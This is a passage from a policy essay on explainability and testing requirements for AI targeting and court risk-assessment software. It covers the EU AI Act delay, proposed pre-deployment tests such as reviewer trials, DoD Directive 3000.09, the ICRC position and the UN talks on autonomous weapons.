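A second reply is that a rival's haste doesn't make an army's own system work. If China fields an unreliable targeting system next month, American software won't get any better at identifying buildings. The race gives an army a reason to accept some risk in exchange for a real advantage, so the army first has to find out whether its system provides one. That usually takes testing, and often some explanation of why the system failed in tests.

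### Backlogs in court and delay in Europe

Courts rarely compete with each other, but they have backlogs. About 80,000 criminal cases were waiting in the Crown Court in England and Wales at the end of 2025. Suppose a judge has six hours a day for bail hearings and spends 15 minutes on each. She can hear 24 a day. If checking the evidence behind each risk score adds five minutes, she can hear only 18, and six people wait at least another day, perhaps in jail. If she checks the evidence only when the defence disputes the score, in one case out of five, she can hear about 22.

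Because the harm from a court backlog is easy to count and wrongful detentions are hard to detect, a ministry that judges its courts by their backlog will tend to give explanations too little weight, even without pressure from a rival.

Companies that sell software to courts compete with each other, and if one publishes its formula, the others can copy it, so none wants to go first. The Public Safety Assessment avoided this problem because its creators weren't trying to make money from it. A court system can solve the problem for commercial tools by refusing to buy secret ones. Every seller then has to disclose its formula, and none loses a contract to a more secretive rival.

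The EU's AI Act works in a similar way for a whole market, since its duties also apply to foreign companies that sell there. The duties for high-risk systems, including those that help judges apply the law, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify digital rules and make European companies more competitive. The duties for systems used in courts are now due to take effect on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

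Competitiveness is a weak reason to delay these particular duties. A European company that sells risk scores to European courts isn't at a disadvantage if its American rivals have to meet the same requirements. The costs may still hurt small companies more than large ones, and some developers might decide not to sell to courts. But developers gain the most from the delay, while the risk falls on defendants, who have no say in which software a court buys.

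The Commission had a better practical reason for delay, which was that the technical standards telling developers how to comply were late. A company can't easily meet a requirement to be "sufficiently transparent" if nobody has said what would be sufficient. This justifies waiting for the standards, but it is a weaker reason to postpone simpler duties, such as telling a defendant that software played a part in the decision to detain him.

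## What could a system be required to show before deployment?

A duty to make systems "sufficiently transparent" is hard to enforce because almost any developer can claim to have met it. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) cites earlier research that found no definitive working definition of explainability, and an analysis that found the EU AI Act's rules too abstract to yield specific measurements. It defines an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding of something, in a given context and for a given goal. A heat map of Colonel Holt's suspected command post would qualify if she learned anything from it. The paper also proposes adding correctness to the definition, which would rule out more explanations.

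Whether an explanation is good enough depends on its use. Sheh and Monteath think a service robot can reasonably give the explanation its user is most likely to accept, as long as it fits what the robot does. For investigations and legal compliance, they want an explanation drawn from the process that made the decision. They warn that users may be unable to tell these two kinds of explanation apart, so somebody has to check which kind a system gives before users rely on it.

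Specific tests are easier to enforce. Here are six, with invented pass marks:

| Requirement | A possible pass mark |
| --- | --- |
| An interpretable model where one performs as well | An opaque model is allowed only if it beats the best interpretable one by 2 percentage points on new cases |
| A provenance record with every recommendation | An outsider picks 100 recommendations and can trace every fact to a source and a date |
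| Explanations that track planted causes | The explanation names the cause in 95 of 100 cases where it matters, and in at most 5 of 100 where it doesn't |
| A reviewer trial with seeded errors | Reviewers catch clearly more errors with explanations than without |
| Independent access | An examiner can run her own cases within two weeks of asking |
| Logs | An outsider can rebuild a three-month-old recommendation from saved files |

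### Testing the model and its data

Comparing the accuracy of an opaque model with that of an interpretable one shows whether the opacity is needed. The test is useful for risk scores because Rudin found that simple models usually predict reoffending about as well as complex ones. A court agency with good records could probably run the comparison in a few weeks. The test is nearly pointless for software that analyzes drone footage, because no interpretable model is close to as accurate.

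The comparison needs many cases. With 1,000 cases and an accuracy of about 68%, each model's measured accuracy could be off by 3 points, which is more than the 2-point margin. The company selling the opaque model shouldn't build the interpretable one, because it gains if that model does badly. A court system could instead publish its data without names and invite universities to compete to build the interpretable model, though an age and a list of arrests may be enough to identify someone.

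A provenance record exposes old, mistaken or contradictory evidence, and it works for any system that draws on stored data, however opaque the model. Printing the record takes almost no work if the database already holds a source and date for each entry. Otherwise, staff have to go through the entries by hand, which could take years for a database as old as the one behind the Minab strike. A sample of 100 recommendations is reasonably informative, because if 3% of all recommendations had a faulty record, there would be a more than 95% chance of finding at least one in the sample.

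At Minab, commanders reportedly ignored a warning that their data were old. The software should therefore block any recommendation based on evidence older than a set limit until a named officer approves it. The officer may approve it without checking the evidence, but investigators will know whom to question.

An examiner can test an explanation method by training two copies of Holt's model, only one of which should learn to rely on roof antennas. The first copy learns from pictures in which every building with a roof antenna is a command post. The second learns from pictures in which antennas appear at random, so they don't help it identify command posts. She then paints out some antennas to confirm that this changes the first copy's answers but not the second's. The explanation method should cite the antenna for the first copy and not for the second. The second copy is needed because a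 method that highlighted antennas everywhere would pass a test on the first copy alone.

This test catches explanations that look plausible but don't depend on what the model learned, like some of the heat maps that Adebayo and colleagues examined. The test is unnecessary for a points table. Training two copies of a small image model takes little compute, but a court probably can't afford to retrain a large language model. The examiner would instead have to plant the cause in the input, as Young did with tags and a professor's opinion.

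A planted cause is usually simpler than a real one. A method that can detect a model's reliance on an antenna may still miss its reliance on a combination of phones, cars and the time of night. The examiner also has to keep the planted causes secret, or developers will tune their methods to find them.

### A trial of reviewers

A faithful explanation may still not help anybody catch an error. To find out, an examiner prepares 200 recommendations of which 20 are wrong, and gives them to two similar groups of reviewers who don't know which ones. Only one group sees explanations. Suppose the results are:

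| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations caught, out of 20 | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 180 | 9 (5%) | 12 (6.7%) |

The detection gain is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, and reviewers with explanations reject an extra 1.7% of the right recommendations. Whether that is good enough depends on the stakes. Leaving aside the cost of producing and reading explanations, the earlier formula says they are worth having when:

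d > (1−p)·f·B / (p·L)

The value of p should be the error rate in real use, not the 10% the examiner chose. Suppose it is 5%. If acting on a wrong recommendation does 100 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, a detection gain above about 0.003 is enough. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, as they are for a naval officer facing an incoming missile, the gain must exceed about 0.32, so explanations with a gain of 0.30 would narrowly fail.

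Twenty errors are too few to measure the gain precisely, because the result depends on six of them. If explanations made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in nine. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −1 to 54 percentage points, so the explanations might help a great deal or not at all. The change in rejected recommendations is also uncertain, and could be anywhere from a 3-point decrease to a 7-point increase.

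With 200 errors and the same percentages, the interval for the detection gain would shrink to about 20 to 39 points. Getting 200 errors takes 2,000 recommendations. At five minutes each, the two groups would need about 333 hours in total, roughly a day's work for 40 people. Using 40 people is better than using four, because with only two reviewers in each group, the difference might only reflect one pair's greater skill.

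Reviewers tend to be less alert when errors are rare. Making half of the recommendations in a test wrong would save the examiner time, but even a rate of 10% may make reviewers look better at catching errors than they would be in real use, where errors may be rarer.

The errors used in a trial also have to resemble real ones, such as a school that an old database entry lists as a naval building, or a man mistaken for a militant because he uses the militant's old phone. If officers will have 20 seconds per name in a war, a trial that gives them five minutes won't show how well they would perform.

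The trial suits any system whose output a person reviews. It is the most useful of the six tests because it measures what explanations are supposed to achieve, and a developer can't pass it with a chart that only looks convincing.

### Access and logs

Independent access can expose faults that the developer didn't think to look for. It works best in court, where Daniel Reyes's lawyer has a strong reason to look for errors in his risk score and a judge can protect trade secrets with a confidentiality order, as in *Pickett*. Experts cost more than computing time, so a court system could charge companies a fee for each contract to pay for defence experts. Nobody represents the target before a strike, so an army has to appoint an examiner and give her a reason to look hard, for instance by judging her on the faults she finds.

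Logs help investigators find the cause of an error before it happens again, though they can't prevent the first one. They should include the model version, its inputs and settings, and what the reviewer saw on screen and for how long. Storing all this is cheap, even with a copy of every model version. At a terabyte each, a year of monthly versions would fit on a hard drive or two. Many language models pick their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently the next day. Their logs should also record the random numbers, or investigators will have to rerun the case many times and report how often the original answer comes back.

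An autonomous weapon that destroys itself when it strikes has to transmit its log before impact. Enemy jamming can prevent this, and an army that expects jamming may have to accept that some strikes will leave no log. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for adopting autonomous systems quickly. But it also calls for systematic analysis after each mission so that the force learns where a system fails, and that analysis depends on good logs.

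### Existing rules on new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires states to review new weapons. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, the state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer can't determine this for an autonomous drone without knowing how the drone behaves around civilians, so a serious review needs realistic tests and may need to establish which cues the drone relies on.

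But Article 36 doesn't mention explanations, set a pass mark or require states to publish their findings. Experts also disagree about whether it covers software like Holt's, which recommends targets but doesn't fire weapons. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

The Pentagon also has a policy specifically on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the current version requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and "realistic" operational tests. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins.

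The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* calls for interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators" and give "transparent feedback on system status". An operator should be able to see what the weapon will do and what she has to do herself. These rules on controls and displays may be the closest the directive comes to requiring explanations, but neither phrase requires the weapon to show why it chose a target.

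The approval process has been hard to assess from outside. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that officials can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and that in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said no weapon had yet been required to go through it. After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons under review with reporters, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

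Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive, and the White House wants yearly reviews after that. The latest published version still seems to be the one from January 2023, the most recent update listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision. He asked how the Pentagon would offset them if the new version compressed testing or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force.

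The update could also change which systems the directive covers. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS wants the definition to include software that commands weapons as well as the weapons. That would be an improvement, but CSIS's proposed wording still depends on whether the software can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A system that waits for Holt's approval might not count, even if she approves everything within seconds.

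### The Red Cross position

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This is stricter than the directive, and it rightly focuses on effects, because a commander needs to know what a weapon will hit. A perfect account of the weapon's calculations is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Close-in missile defences would probably meet the ICRC's standard, but a drone that uses a neural network to look for command posts in an unfamiliar town probably wouldn't.

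But "sufficiently" has to be defined with a number. An examiner could give commanders 200 simulated missions, ask them to predict what the weapon will attack in each, and then run the simulations. If their predictions are wrong in 30 missions, they don't understand the weapon well enough to set limits on it. The missions could be based on existing scenarios. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists workshops this year that used realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. But in a real mission, the enemy may do something the scenario writers didn't think of.

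In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also proposes limiting what autonomous weapons may attack. It would ban those that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are legitimate targets only while the enemy uses them. The paper's example is a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and only civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

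This restriction would achieve much of what people hope explanations will achieve. A building becomes a command post through its use, so Holt couldn't send an autonomous drone to hunt for one, and nobody would have to work out whether the drone could tell a headquarters from a taxi office. The military disadvantage is that an enemy who puts his headquarters in ordinary houses would be safe from autonomous weapons, though not from strikes that a person has approved.

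### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, so it wouldn't apply to most decision-support software.

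According to the ICRC, one paragraph of the July 2026 draft prohibited using a weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. Another required "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" in how these weapons operate. The draft also called for tests in realistic and variable conditions. The ICRC urged states to keep all these provisions.

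UNODA's list of documents shows that a revised draft went out on 3 September and the group adopted its report by consensus the next day. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result the following week. According to an automatic transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, but he didn't mention explainability.

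At the same meeting, Austria complained that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. This doesn't prove that the explainability clause was one of the paragraphs that disappeared. But the chair's wording is closer to Wood's standard, under which soldiers need to know what a weapon will do, than to a demand for an explanation of why the weapon does it.

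The next decision came on 21 November. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, and that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked negotiations on a binding treaty. The experts instead have 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

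The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

No binding rule is likely before 2029. The experts could use the time to agree on tests, which may matter as much as whether the rule is binding. A treaty that only required commanders to "understand" their weapons would be hard to enforce, since each government would judge its own commanders. If a voluntary text described a prediction test or a reviewer trial, armies could write it into purchase contracts. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, pointed out at a briefing during the March talks that armies set many of their requirements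 when they buy a system.

### Enforcing the tests

Many military systems are secret, so outsiders can't see whether they passed. A government could give independent examiners security clearance and have them report to the legislature. The examiners could publish the size of each trial and whether the system passed, without naming the system or its targets. But the army would decide what the examiners see, and the government would decide how many there are. The Pentagon's waiver board could also drop the tests unless Congress wrote them into law. Courts have a simpler remedy, since they can refuse to buy a system whose maker won't allow an examination.

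Developers also update models after approval. If they do so monthly, an annual review like the one planned for Directive 3000.09 could miss eleven of twelve versions, so an approval should apply to a single version. The army could rerun 2,000 saved cases on each new version overnight, and hold a new reviewer trial if more than 20 outputs change. But a new version can give the same answers for different reasons. It might identify the same buildings by their phones instead of their antennas, and then fail in a town without phone service.

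Repeating the full reviewer trial every month would catch more. It would take about 4,000 hours a year, or two full-time jobs, which is little for software with more than 100,000 users. It would be harder to write 200 new and believable errors each month so that reviewers don't learn to recognise the old ones. Armies also need a quick way to deal with a dangerous flaw in the middle of a war. They could switch back to the last approved version during the trial of the new one, provided the older version doesn't have the same flaw.

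The hardest problem may be explanations that exist only to satisfy a rule. A company can attach a paragraph to every recommendation, and officers can click past it. An army could test for this by adding false recommendations to real work without warning and counting how many the officers catch. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags.

If one recommended target in 100 is fake and each officer reviews 50 a day, 40 officers will see 200 fakes in ten working days. That is enough for a fairly precise measurement under real conditions, including time pressure. Knowing that some targets are fake also gives officers a reason to read the explanations.

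The software has to remove each false target as soon as the officer has decided on it. If it fails to, the army could bomb a harmless taxi office that its own examiner added to the list as a test. Inserting false targets only in lists that need a second approval would lower this risk, though an officer who knows that somebody will check her decision may be less careful. Courts can't put false entries in a real defendant's file. They could mix closed cases into judges' training instead, but judges would know that their decisions in training couldn't send anyone to jail.
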